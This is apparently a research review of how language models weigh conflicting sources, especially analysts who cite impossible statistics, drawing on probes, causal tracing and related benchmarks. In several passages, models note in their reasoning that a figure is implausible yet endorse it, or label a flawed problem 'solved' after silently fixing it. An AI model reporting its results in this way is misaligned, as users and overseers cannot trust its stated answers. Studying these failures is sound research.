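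In all three settings, the bare claim has a hedge such as "around" that the fuller versions drop. In the public health chat, the other three sources all say "about" or "around", so an epidemiologist who gives an unhedged figure stands out. The version with a misapplied method and no statistics also drops the hedge, so it gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Compared with the bare claim, it raised the analyst's share by 6 points in venture capital and 10 in public health, and lowered it by 2 in marketing. A valid method with statistics raised it by about 37 points in each setting. The missing hedge is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, although the misapplied jargon may have reduced trust in the analyst and hidden part of the effect of dropping the hedge.

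Length is less of a concern. In venture capital, the message with a valid method and statistics had about twice as much influence as the one with a misapplied method and a fit statistic, though they are almost the same length (25 and 24 words). The gap in length is much larger in public health, though, at 63 words to 36.

### Technical language that suits the task

A better explanation is that models respond to whether a message reads like competent analysis. Pradhan and Goley mainly argue this too. They say models respond to "methodology register", the style in which analysts normally describe their work. They make a separate, weaker claim about numeric precision.

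The averages by setting fit this explanation. Adding a valid methodology description to the bare claim raised the analyst's share by 19 points in venture capital, 25 in marketing and 28 in public health. Adding valid statistics raised it by a further 18, 13 and 9 points. But when the method was misapplied, adding a statistic raised the share by only 2 to 4 points. If figures increased trust by themselves, they should have helped about as much when the method was misapplied.

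However, the two kinds of message contain different statistics. The misapplied versions give measures such as R² = 0.89, which describes how well a statistical model fits its data. The valid versions give an interval for how far off the headline figure might be, which is more relevant to the question. No message combines a misapplied method with a narrow interval, so we don't know whether fine precision would compensate for a poor method.

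The amount of jargon doesn't explain the results either. Pradhan and Goley found that technical terms made up about 15% of the words in the misapplied venture capital message, compared with 7% in the valid one. For the marketing messages, the figures were 14% and 11%. In both settings, the message with the higher share of jargon had less influence.

OLMo is a partial exception. It named the analyst with the misapplied method as most reliable in 64% of answers, and in 78% when the message included a fit statistic. The other models did so in 16 to 37% of answers across the two versions. In public health, adding the statistic raised OLMo's figure from 48% to 77%, so it may well have treated a number as a credibility cue even when the method was wrong. OLMo relied on that analyst much less in its estimates, where the analyst's share was 32 to 54% with the fit statistic.

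The comparison of scientists and spiritual leaders in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, which tested six models including Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, supports the same conclusion. People in an earlier study had rated empty New Age statements as more credible when they came from a scientist (4.34 out of 7) than from a spiritual leader (3.69). Most of the models rated them as more credible from the spiritual leader, and generally favoured the scientist only for the physics versions. General deference to science would have produced the human pattern. The models' ratings seem to have depended on whether the wording suited the speaker, although the test used only two statements in each style.

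It is harder to tell whether models respond to a good method or to the look of one. The valid venture capital message states that the data came from Salesforce, a sales database, and covered 18 months, while the misapplied message gives neither detail. A sensible person would want to know both, and would trust the analyst who provided them more. The valid message's only real jargon, the Bonferroni correction, adds little, because it accounts for many tests and the question is about a single overall rate.

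Pradhan and Goley raise a similar possibility about their measurements of the models' internals, which may reflect whether the statistical terms suit the study. Suitability is a legitimate reason for trust. The impossible statistics are the only part of the experiment where the message looks careful but is partly unsound, and the answer there depends on the setting and the model. A useful addition would be a methodology description with a serious flaw stated in plain words, such as a sample that leaves out cancelled accounts.

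### Nonsense mathematics and irrelevant neuroscience

People also give credit for technical material that they can't evaluate. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two pieces of research from their abstracts, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. Each participant saw one of the two abstracts with an added final sentence that announced a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects" and gave an equation. Eriksson adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and it meant nothing in either abstract.

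On a scale from 0 to 100, the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. The advantage was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences, and 13.9 among those with degrees in other fields such as education. The 69 participants with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the abstract with the equation 1.3 points lower, which was not a statistically significant difference. Experience reading research didn't reduce the effect, which was at least as large among people who had read over 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspects that mathematical training explains the difference between the groups but notes that the experiment didn't test this.

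Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found something similar with brain research. They gave people good explanations of psychological findings and bad ones that just restated the findings. Some explanations also began with an irrelevant remark about the brain, such as that brain scans linked the effect to frontal lobe circuitry "known to be involved in self-knowledge". According to Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, these remarks made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and to students in a neuroscience class, but not to experts. Experts found good explanations less satisfying with the remarks than without them.

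Väth and colleagues ran a preregistered online version with 430 people, ranging from people without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations raised their ratings mainly among less expert participants. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. But in classroom tests with 887 biology and biochemistry students, the good explanation without neuroscience did best.

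The misapplied methods had little influence on the models, but this doesn't show that models are harder to fool than Eriksson's participants, because Eriksson added nonsense to respectable research, whereas the misapplied versions replaced the respectable part. A closer comparison is between a valid method alone and the same method with impossible statistics added. In venture capital, Haiku, Qwen and OLMo gave the analyst more influence after the nonsensical addition, much as Eriksson's readers outside the sciences responded to the equation. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst almost no more influence, which resembles the response of readers with technical degrees.

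Neither human study varied numeric precision, yet an equation and a remark about frontal lobes impressed people who couldn't judge them. If models learned a similar tendency from human writing, an impossibly narrow interval might lead some of them to treat a source as more reliable simply because the interval looks like the work of someone who knows statistics.

### Would people reject impossible precision?

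Pradhan and Goley also claim that "recognizably impossible precision breaks the heuristic in humans, but not in LLMs". They didn't show their chats to any people, and neither of the two studies they cite for the human heuristic appears to have tested impossible figures. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer studied geography answers and price guesses, and their precise answers were possible ones, such as the "2,611 miles" quoted in InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. Reber and Schwarz (1999) studied how the ease of perceiving a statement affects whether people believe it.

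Collins and Mandel (2019) offer better support in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*. They write that people may take precision as a sign of expertise "unless the precision is perceived to be unwarranted", and cite 1995 work by Budescu and Wallsten. But this is a remark in their introduction, and their first experiment didn't include a figure too precise to be believed. It compared a financial adviser who called a rise in a share price "unlikely" with one who gave it "about a 20% chance".

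Collins and Mandel also describe experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark in which forecasters called an event improbable and it then happened. Forecasters who gave a number, whether 20% or a range of 10 to 30%, kept more credibility than those who said "unlikely". Before people knew the outcome, the format made no significant difference, so even ordinary precision doesn't always make a forecaster more credible.

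Estate agents backed away from prices stated to the cent, but amateurs kept offering more as the digits increased. Impossible precision probably puts people off only if they can recognise it. To reject an interval of 74.97 to 75.03%, a reader has to know roughly how wide an interval from 2,400 accounts should be, and even people with statistical training often misread intervals. An article from the Association for Psychological Science warns that charlatans may use false precision to seem expert, which would be a poor strategy if most audiences recognised it. Opus called the analyst the least reliable source in almost a third of its answers, and may have judged that interval more harshly than many investors would.

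## Do models notice impossible figures, and why do they still trust the source?

The analyst lost some influence by giving an interval of 74.97 to 75.03%, but all six models still gave that analyst more weight than one who made a bare claim. Perhaps the models can't tell that such an interval is impossible. Pradhan and Goley tested this by showing the models the analyst's message without the rest of the chat.

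### Reviewing a single message

They told each model that it was a statistical reviewer and asked it to check a colleague's claim "for any statistical issues". Each model reviewed each version of the message 80 times in each setting. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compared every review with a description of the actual flaw and recorded whether the reviewer had found that flaw, raised only other concerns, or raised none. The table shows how often each model found the flaw in the impossible statistics.

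| Model | Venture capital (interval) | Public health (correlation) | Marketing (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 97% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 96% | 15% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 93% | 1% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 20% | 23% |

Either Pradhan or Goley also classified 100 reviews by hand and disagreed with the automated judge on five, all of which it had judged too strictly.

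Some reviews include the right calculation. Opus worked out how wide the interval should be for 2,400 accounts and concluded that the reported one was roughly 50 times too narrow. Sonnet also rejected the interval but put the factor at about 30. The correct factor is nearly 60, so Sonnet may have compared half the correct width with the full reported width.

However, the models criticised every message they reviewed, including all the valid ones, so criticism alone is little help in deciding whom to trust. The percentages in the table partly avoid this problem because they exclude vague complaints. But Pradhan and Goley don't report how often the models complained that the valid interval of 72 to 78% was too narrow, or that the valid correlation of 0.71 was too high. Opus's calculation suggests it could tell the two intervals apart. A model could score well on the correlation, though, just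 by being suspicious of any high value.

The low scores in marketing are also hard to interpret, because a reviewer got credit only for pointing out the limit of a permutation test, which the analyst never mentions.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models can detect made-up statistics but don't use this ability when they weigh several sources. This conclusion fits the venture capital interval well. It fits the public health correlation less well, since GPT-5.4 rarely objected to the correlation even when asked for a review. It hardly applies to the marketing p-value.

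Even for the interval, the tests differ in two ways. The review covers one message instead of a whole chat, and it asks for problems instead of an estimate. Pradhan and Goley attribute the difference in results mostly to the other sources in the chat, but the change of task could explain it equally well. They could have separated the two explanations by showing a model only the analyst's message and asking for an estimate, or by showing it the whole chat and asking for a review. In some chats they did tell the models to check the statistics, with mixed results.

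### Doubts in the written reasoning

Five of the six models show the reasoning they write before answering; OpenAI's interface doesn't return GPT-5.4's. Pradhan and Goley had Claude Haiku 4.5 read this reasoning and record whether it contained doubts about the impossible statistics and whether it endorsed the analyst anyway.

| Model | Questioned the figure, venture capital | Endorsed the analyst despite the doubt, venture capital | Questioned the figure, marketing | Questioned the figure, public health |
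|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 77% | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 48% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 65% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16% | 58% | 5.4% | 3.9% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 12% | 48% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

As reviewers, these models caught the interval at least 95% of the time, but they questioned it in at most 29% of their answers to the chats. In the other two settings, they rarely raised doubts, and when they did, they usually still endorsed the analyst.

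In one venture capital chat, Opus called the analyst's confidence interval "extraordinarily narrow" and wrote that the precision seemed unrealistic for real customer data. It then described the analyst's 75% as "the most methodologically rigorous despite the suspiciously tight confidence interval" and answered 75%.

Some of this is defensible, since the other sources barely explain their figures. A careful person might decide that the analyst got the interval wrong but probably calculated the retention rate correctly. The percentages also appear to include chats where other sources agree with the analyst, which makes endorsing the figure more reasonable. Opus's answer of exactly 75% is harder to justify, because someone with real doubts about the analyst's work would normally move at least a little towards the other sources.

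The automated judge wasn't very reliable at spotting doubts. In a sample of 100 answers, it marked the reasoning as questioning a source in 21 and the human reader did so in 24, but they agreed on only 13. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.46 for this label and 0.74 for whether the model endorsed the source. Pradhan and Goley say the judge was conservative, so the true rates of questioning are probably higher. The sample supports this only weakly, because the judge missed 11 doubts that the human found but also marked eight that the human didn't.

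The models' estimates are better evidence that the judge missed some doubts. The impossible interval cut the analyst's share of influence on Opus from 72% to 60%. If only the 15% of answers with a recorded doubt had changed, the analyst's influence in those answers would have had to fall to about zero, yet the judge recorded an endorsement in 65% of them. A similar calculation for Sonnet gives the same result. This check is rough because shares of influence don't average exactly, but it suggests that the judge overlooked many doubts, or that the models gave the analyst less weight without writing down why.

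Four of the models can also answer without writing out their reasoning first, and turning reasoning off changed little. The table shows how much a valid method and valid statistics raised the SPI compared with a bare claim, in chats where the analyst had no allies.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
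| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Pradhan and Goley report that SPI with impossible statistics stayed within 0.03 of SPI with valid ones, with reasoning on or off. However, in the baseline figures for another of their experiments, Sonnet's gap was 0.08 with reasoning on. They conclude that reasoning neither causes the problem nor corrects it. But these figures are averages over the three settings, so they don't show how strongly some models reacted to the venture capital interval. Reasoning could help a model catch that interval without changing the average much.

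### What a probe can find inside a model

A model might also notice a flaw without mentioning it. Pradhan and Goley looked for signs of this in the internal workings of Qwen and OLMo, the two models that anyone can download.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers (64 in both of these models). At every layer, each token has a long list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layers use. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one fact from these activations, such as whether the statistics in a chat are valid or impossible.

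Pradhan and Goley built their probes by running both kinds of chat through the model and averaging the activations for each kind. The difference between the two averages gives a direction. The probe scores a new chat by how far its activations lie along that direction.

They measured success with the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a random chat of the first kind scores higher than a random chat of the second kind. If two valid chats score 3 and 5 and two impossible ones score 2 and 4, the valid chat scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC of 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

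A probe could do well within one setting by detecting a particular word, such as "Salesforce". Pradhan and Goley therefore built each probe on one setting and tested it on another. The probes use activations from layer 8 at the last token of the prompt, and the table gives their average AUC over the six possible combinations.

| What the probe had to tell apart | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Valid or misapplied method, both with statistics | 0.83 | 0.92 |
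| Valid or misapplied method, both without statistics | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Statistics or none, after a valid method | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Statistics or none, after a misapplied method | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Valid or impossible statistics | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Linear probes trained in one setting could detect the type of method and the presence of statistics in another, but they could barely detect whether the statistics were valid. The AUC for validity stayed at or below 0.60 at every layer of both models. A more flexible probe that can detect nonlinear patterns did no better.

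Pradhan and Goley also checked whether the method probe was picking up message length or jargon density. The messages with misapplied methods are shorter, and length alone could separate the two kinds fairly well. When they removed the effect of length, OLMo's average AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so length explains some of the result but not most of it. Removing the effect of jargon density left the AUC high in both models, at 0.93 for Qwen and 0.89 for OLMo.

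The method signal also weakened as the models reasoned. Just after the written reasoning, the average AUC was 0.64 for Qwen and 0.71 for OLMo.

Pradhan and Goley report that probes for validity did carry over between settings when the models saw the analyst's message on its own, with average AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88. They infer that the models detect the flaw in isolation and that the signal disappears in the chats. However, their averages treat a completely reversed ranking as a perfect one. For example, a probe built on public health ranked every venture capital pair backwards, and its AUC of 0 was counted as 1. Without this adjustment, the averages fall to about 0.40 and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

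A probe that detected invalid statistics in general shouldn't reverse when the setting changes. The probes may simply have learned to recognise tiny p-values or large numbers. The impossible versions in venture capital and marketing both contain a p-value with a string of zeros, while the one in public health contains a higher correlation. This would explain why the results agree in the first two settings and reverse in public health.

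The probes' failure to carry over between the chat settings is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each setting has a different kind of flaw. A model could register all three flaws but represent them differently, and a probe built on one would then fail on the others. Within the venture capital chats alone, a probe on OLMo separated valid from impossible statistics with an AUC of 0.995, so OLMo still had information at the end of the prompt that distinguished the two versions. But this doesn't show that OLMo recognised the interval as impossible, because the probe could have learned just the digits of "74.97".

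These problems come from having only three templates, each with an optimistic and a pessimistic version. If the chats had contained hundreds of intervals, with sample sizes that made some possible and others impossible, a probe couldn't have succeeded by recognising particular digits.

Some studies have found information inside models that their answers don't reflect. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that a linear probe detected corrupted context almost perfectly, although the information didn't affect the model's answers or its stated confidence. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested the small model Qwen 2.5 7B on cases written by physicians, some of which described a medical hazard. A probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982, but the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper reports the difference as a 53-point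 gap, but subtracting the two figures isn't meaningful because AUC measures ranking and 45.1% is a detection rate. The gap does seem real, but a probe is also trained on labelled examples that show which differences matter, and the model answers without them.

### Tracing the effect of the analyst's words

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Pradhan and Goley used causal tracing to see which parts of the chat affected the estimate. This method damages part of the input and then repairs it at one point inside the model. They used it mainly on Qwen, in four steps.

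1. They ran a chat through the model and recorded its answer. They skipped the reasoning by starting the answer themselves, so that the model's next token was the first digit of its estimate. They then averaged the possible digits, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each.
2. They added random noise to the analyst's description of the method and statistics as it entered the model, and recorded how the answer changed.
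3. They ran the noisy chat again, but at one layer they put back the original activations for one part of the text.
4. They measured how much of the original answer returned, then repeated the process for other layers and other parts of the text.

The measure of recovery is

recovery = (repaired answer − noisy answer) / (original answer − noisy answer)

If the average first digit is 7 in the original run, 5 with noise and 6.5 after the repair, the repair restores 1.5 of the 2 points lost, so the recovery is 0.75.

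In Qwen's lower layers, putting back the activations for the analyst's words restored much of the original answer. From around layers 46 to 52 onwards, the last token of the prompt mattered more, apparently because the model had by then moved the relevant information there, where it produces its answer. OLMo showed a similar pattern, but the effects were smaller and the change came at a much earlier layer.

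This is good evidence that the analyst's description influences the estimate. The curves for valid and impossible statistics were also nearly identical, which Pradhan and Goley take as a sign that Qwen doesn't distinguish between them. But the messages are nearly identical too, differing by only two characters in public health, so a model that did distinguish between the statistics might still produce much the same curve.

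The first digit is also a crude measure of an estimate. It is the same for 70% and 79%, and it can mislead in public health, where the epidemiologist says 10.5% and the others say about 3%. If a model's estimate moves from 3% to 8%, the first digit rises from 3 to 8, but if it moves from 3% to 10.5%, the first digit falls to 1.

When two other sources agreed, the effect of the analyst's words almost disappeared in Qwen and shrank to roughly a third of its size in OLMo. Pradhan and Goley describe agreement among the sources as a gate on how much the analyst's presentation matters. Some of this would happen in any sensible weighted average, though, because the weight of one source matters less when others give similar figures.

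A related technique, direct logit attribution, measures how much each component of the model pushes the next digit towards the analyst's figure or towards the other sources' figure. In Qwen, a valid method increased the push towards the analyst's figure, and a misapplied one reduced it. Replacing valid statistics with impossible ones made almost no difference. Pradhan and Goley note that the technique captures only direct contributions, so a component could still counteract the impossible statistics indirectly.

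All of these results come from Qwen and OLMo, which handled the impossible interval badly. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 handled it better, but outsiders can't inspect their activations. The tests are therefore weak evidence about what happens inside a model that discounts the interval. The tests also leave out the reasoning stage, where such a model could do the arithmetic.

### Does further training help?

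The Allen Institute has released OLMo 3 at several stages of its training, so Pradhan and Goley could test whether later stages made it better at judging sources. The first stage they tested is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The next is direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The last two versions come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model is rewarded for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

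The table gives two differences in SPI for chats where the analyst has no allies. The first is SPI with a valid method minus SPI with a misapplied one. The second is the discernment gap between valid and impossible statistics.

| Training stage | Valid minus misapplied method | Discernment gap |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.39 | 0.02 |
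| Reinforcement learning, version 3.0 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, version 3.1 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

OLMo became more sensitive to the type of method overall, despite a dip at the second stage. The discernment gap stayed small. It was indistinguishable from zero at the first two stages and clearly positive at the last two. It may have grown slightly during reinforcement learning, but the change is close to the margin of error.

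These figures are also averages over the three settings, and Pradhan and Goley don't give the earlier versions' results by setting. The final version reacted in opposite directions in venture capital and public health, so an earlier version could have had a similar average even if it reacted less strongly in both.

They attribute the overall pattern to how models are trained. In published writing, the vocabulary of careful analysis usually appears in reliable work, so a model learns to associate the two. Published statistics are also nearly always consistent with the study that produced them, so a model gets little practice rejecting ones that aren't. Later training on maths problems rewards a model for reasoning correctly from the numbers in a question, but never for checking whether those numbers are possible.

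This is plausible and fits the table, since training that rewards good reasoning improved OLMo's sensitivity to the method much more than its sensitivity to impossible numbers. But Pradhan and Goley acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models learned this habit from their training text. The earliest version they examined had already been fine-tuned, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the original training text from those of later training. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same problems, but adding impossible figures to some of one copy's problems and rewarding that copy for rejecting them.

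### Other cases of noticing an error and answering anyway

Researchers have found the same mismatch in tasks with only one source, so disagreement between sources can't be the whole explanation. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) collected flawed science questions from about 100 students. They tested four older models on 1,000 of these in three ways: asking the question alone, adding a hint that the model should mention any problem that prevented an answer, and asking whether the question had such a problem.

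| Model | Recognised the flaw when asked to answer | Recognised it with a hint | Recognised it when asked about problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10% | 28% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 25% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11% | 40% | 95% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 49% | 88% |

One of their questions says that a classifier, tested on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, has 95% accuracy, 90% precision and 85% recall, and asks for its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. With 100 cases of each kind, 85% recall means that the classifier finds 85 positives, and 90% precision means that it also wrongly flags about nine negatives. Adding the 15 positives it misses gives about 24 errors in 200 cases, so its accuracy is about 88%, and the stated 95% is impossible. GPT-4 calculated an F1 score of 0.874 without objecting, but pointed out the inconsistency when the researchers asked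 whether the question had a problem.

The last column may overstate the models' ability to recognise invalid questions. Ahn and colleagues report no results for valid questions with the same prompt, so a model that found a problem with every question would score 100%. This is a realistic worry, because Pradhan and Goley's reviewers criticised every valid claim.

Yang and Wang (2026) avoided this weakness in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* by pairing each flawed problem with a valid version. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems and asked them to label each reply "solved" or "cannot solve". With one exception, the models rarely rejected a valid problem. Some of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, rejected all 30 flawed problems. Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject a flawed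 problem in 12 of 90 combined attempts.

In 11 of those 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw and solved a corrected version of the problem, but still labelled the original "solved". In one case, a gauge reading showed the end of a beam had moved down, while the other data implied it had lifted. Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent, ignored it and calculated the lift. Similarly, in the Aurex chat, Opus set aside the absurd interval and kept the 75%. An engineer reading Fable 5.1's whole reply would see the correction, but software reading only the label would miss it.

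The choice of labels also mattered. Yang and Wang retested four Claude models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve", and asked them to give the type of flaw and a reason. Opus 5 rejected all 30 flawed problems, up from 12, and two older models also improved sharply. But three of the four solved fewer of the valid problems. Opus 5 had rejected between 23 and 29 flawed problems in earlier runs with the original labels, and Yang and Wang couldn't identify why its results varied so much.

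Pradhan and Goley ask the model for one number and a brief explanation of how it weighted the sources. The model can express doubts about the analyst's statistics in the explanation or shift its estimate, but nothing in the format prompts it to flag a source as unsound. A field for problems with each source might bring out more doubts. It might also make models trust sound sources less, just as the new labels made some of Yang and Wang's models worse at valid problems.

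Two earlier papers found that reasoning models noticed flaws in questions while thinking but didn't act on this in their answers. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, that recognised contradictory premises in their reasoning but didn't mention them in the answer. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), most reasoning models suspected early on that a question was missing information they needed, but seldom declined to answer it.

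Models also seem to object more readily when a figure is missing than when a suspicious one is supplied. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added an unsupported statement to maths problems and then asked a question that the original problem couldn't answer, such as how much money Jones made in total. When the added statement was that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that the problem gave no financial information, but when it was that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied and answered $42. Across four small models, statements that made the question answerable, like the price, made objections 8 to 30 percentage points less common.

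Madiraju points out that this may be ordinary cooperation, because someone who asks a question is entitled to add an assumption to it. The analyst isn't entitled to simply assume the retention rate. Still, the pattern might help explain the results from the chats. A bare claim obviously lacks evidence, but an analyst who adds an interval, even an impossible one, seems to have supplied everything a reader would look for.

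Even when a model judges a source correctly, that judgment may not affect how it uses the source. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) had models play a game in which a source reports which of two options earns a point. Partway through, the source may start reporting the opposite of every result. The prompt includes one independently verified result, which is enough to show whether the source is lying.

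Two Qwen2.5 models nearly always identified a lying source. Nik Khah separately asked them which of two new options paid, where the right answer was the opposite of the source's report. In the games where they had correctly identified the source as lying, they still followed its report at least 80% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B did so about 60% of the time. When told outright that the source was lying, the Qwen models almost always chose the right option, so they were able to do the task.

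The models had to reply with a single letter, without room to reason, which probably made the second question harder. They also answered it in a new prompt that didn't include their earlier verdict. They may never have checked whether the source was honest, just as a model extracting only a retention rate may never check the width of an interval.

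## How well do models judge sources by other cues?

Models also seem to judge sources poorly by reputation and past accuracy, so their trouble with impossible statistics is probably part of a broader weakness. They respond to many other credibility cues, such as popularity, institutional status and job titles, but they barely distinguish reliable news sites from unreliable ones. Repeating a claim can also make them prefer a source they would otherwise rank near the bottom.

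### Reliable and popular news sites

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) introduce a benchmark called Learn2Discern in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They ask a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. Then they tell it that a particular news site gave a certain figure and ask, "What do you think now?" They create the site's figure by multiplying the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, so it is sometimes correct.

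The 132 news sites are real. Half have high reliability scores and half have low ones. The scores combine several existing sets of ratings. Each half contains equal numbers of sites at three levels of popularity. The prompt names the site without giving its score, so the model has to rely on what it has already learned about the site's reputation.

The benchmark rests on three rules, which Ashkinaze and colleagues call axioms:

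1. A model should change its answer more for a more reliable source.
2. It should change its answer more when a claim would bring it closer to the truth.
3. It should keep a correct answer when a source contradicts it.

The first two rules need a measure of how much the answer changed and of how much the claim could have helped:

change = |first answer − second answer|

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

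Suppose the truth is 60 and the model first answers 40. A claim of 60 has an improvement of 20 − 0 = 20, so the model should move towards it. A claim of 120 has an improvement of 20 − 60 = −40, so the model should ignore it. Source discernment is the rank correlation of the change with the site's reliability score, and truth discernment is the rank correlation of the change with the improvement. Both are 0 for a model that doesn't discriminate and have a maximum of 1.

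In a survey of 299 American chatbot users, most agreed with all three rules and said they would trust a model less if it broke them. The second rule is hard to follow, though, because a model doesn't know the truth. It can follow the rule only as far as it can tell plausible claims from implausible ones.

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models. The highest source discernment score for any single model was 0.06. The table gives results for five of the models. For pairs of trials with the same question and claim but different sites, the third column shows how often the model changed its answer more for the more reliable site. Chance would give 50%.

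| Model | Source discernment | Changed more for the more reliable site | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | 51% | −0.25 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 52% | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 52% | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 51% | 0.22 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.03 | 51% | 0.16 | 56% |

How much models changed their answers had a tiny overall correlation with a site's popularity (0.07), and about half that with its reliability (0.03). When the changes are ranked by size, popularity accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in their ranks.

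The correlations may understate how well models distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones. They pool questions about percentages with questions about national economies, and a change of 10 can be huge in one and trivial in the other. This variation could hide a real response to reliability. The paired comparison avoids this problem by holding the question and claim fixed, and its results are also close to chance. But it counts ties as half, and models kept their first answer in nearly half of all trials, so many ties pull the result towards 50%. A model with a modest preference for reliable sites could still score 52%.

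The researchers assigned claims to sites independently of the sites' scores, so reliable sites were also no more likely than unreliable ones to give the right figure. Following the reliable sites would not have made a model more accurate in this experiment. The test shows whether models use a site's reputation, as a sensible person would when they have no other way to check a claim.

### Knowing a reputation and using it

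Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested whether the models lacked information about the sites' reputations or had it but failed to use it. In one prompt, they told the model to rate the site's reliability before giving its new answer, and to change its answer more for reliable sites. The ratings correlated with the published scores at 0.41, so the models had some information about the sites. How much the models changed their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.09 with the published scores.

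So the models partly misjudged the sites and partly failed to act on their own judgments. The correlation of 0.46 may overstate how much they acted on those judgments, because they rated each site after seeing its claim. An absurd figure could lead a model both to rate the site lower and to keep its first answer, which would produce a correlation even if the model had never considered the site's reputation.

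Asking models for the rating improved source discernment. Asking them to reason step by step improved two of the measures related to truth, and asking them to consider first whether their original answer was right made them better at keeping correct answers. A fourth prompt told models to treat the task as Bayesian updating and give more weight to reliable sources. It improved source discernment but reduced truth discernment, because models changed their answers too much and abandoned correct ones.

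Larger and newer models were better at recognising helpful claims but no better at distinguishing sources. The newest model tested was GPT-5. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so this may have changed.

Learn2Discern can't show how reputation compares with numeric precision. The precision of its claims varies only because numbers were multiplied by different factors (a third of 50 is 16.67, while twice 50 is 100), and Ashkinaze and colleagues did not analyse that variation.

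### Institutions and repetition

Models respond more clearly to a source's type when the prompt states it and they have no prior answer of their own. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and companies. The tables in each pair disagreed on one fact, such as a person's nationality, and came from different invented sources, which were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users.

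The researchers measured how much the sources changed the probability of each answer. If a model gives one table's answer a 50% chance without sources and 60% with them, its preference for that table's source is 10 percentage points. They showed each pair in both orders because models often favour an answer based on its position.

Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to both kinds of individual. Overall, the models ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals. Every model preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers, which fits the finding on popular news sites. Most models slightly preferred sources with academic titles.

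Repeating a claim once was enough to overturn this ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a claim from social media, the least trusted kind of source, and presented that claim in three ways. The table below shows how far each presentation shifted the average preference from that for a single table from one user.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift | Which source models then preferred |
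|---|---|---|
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| The same table twice, from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table, attributed to two users | 6.2 points | Government |

The models responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who supported the claim. The effect was almost as large in the first row, which has no second witness, as in the second row, where a second witness could justify it. When the prompt named two users without repeating the table, the second witness made little difference.

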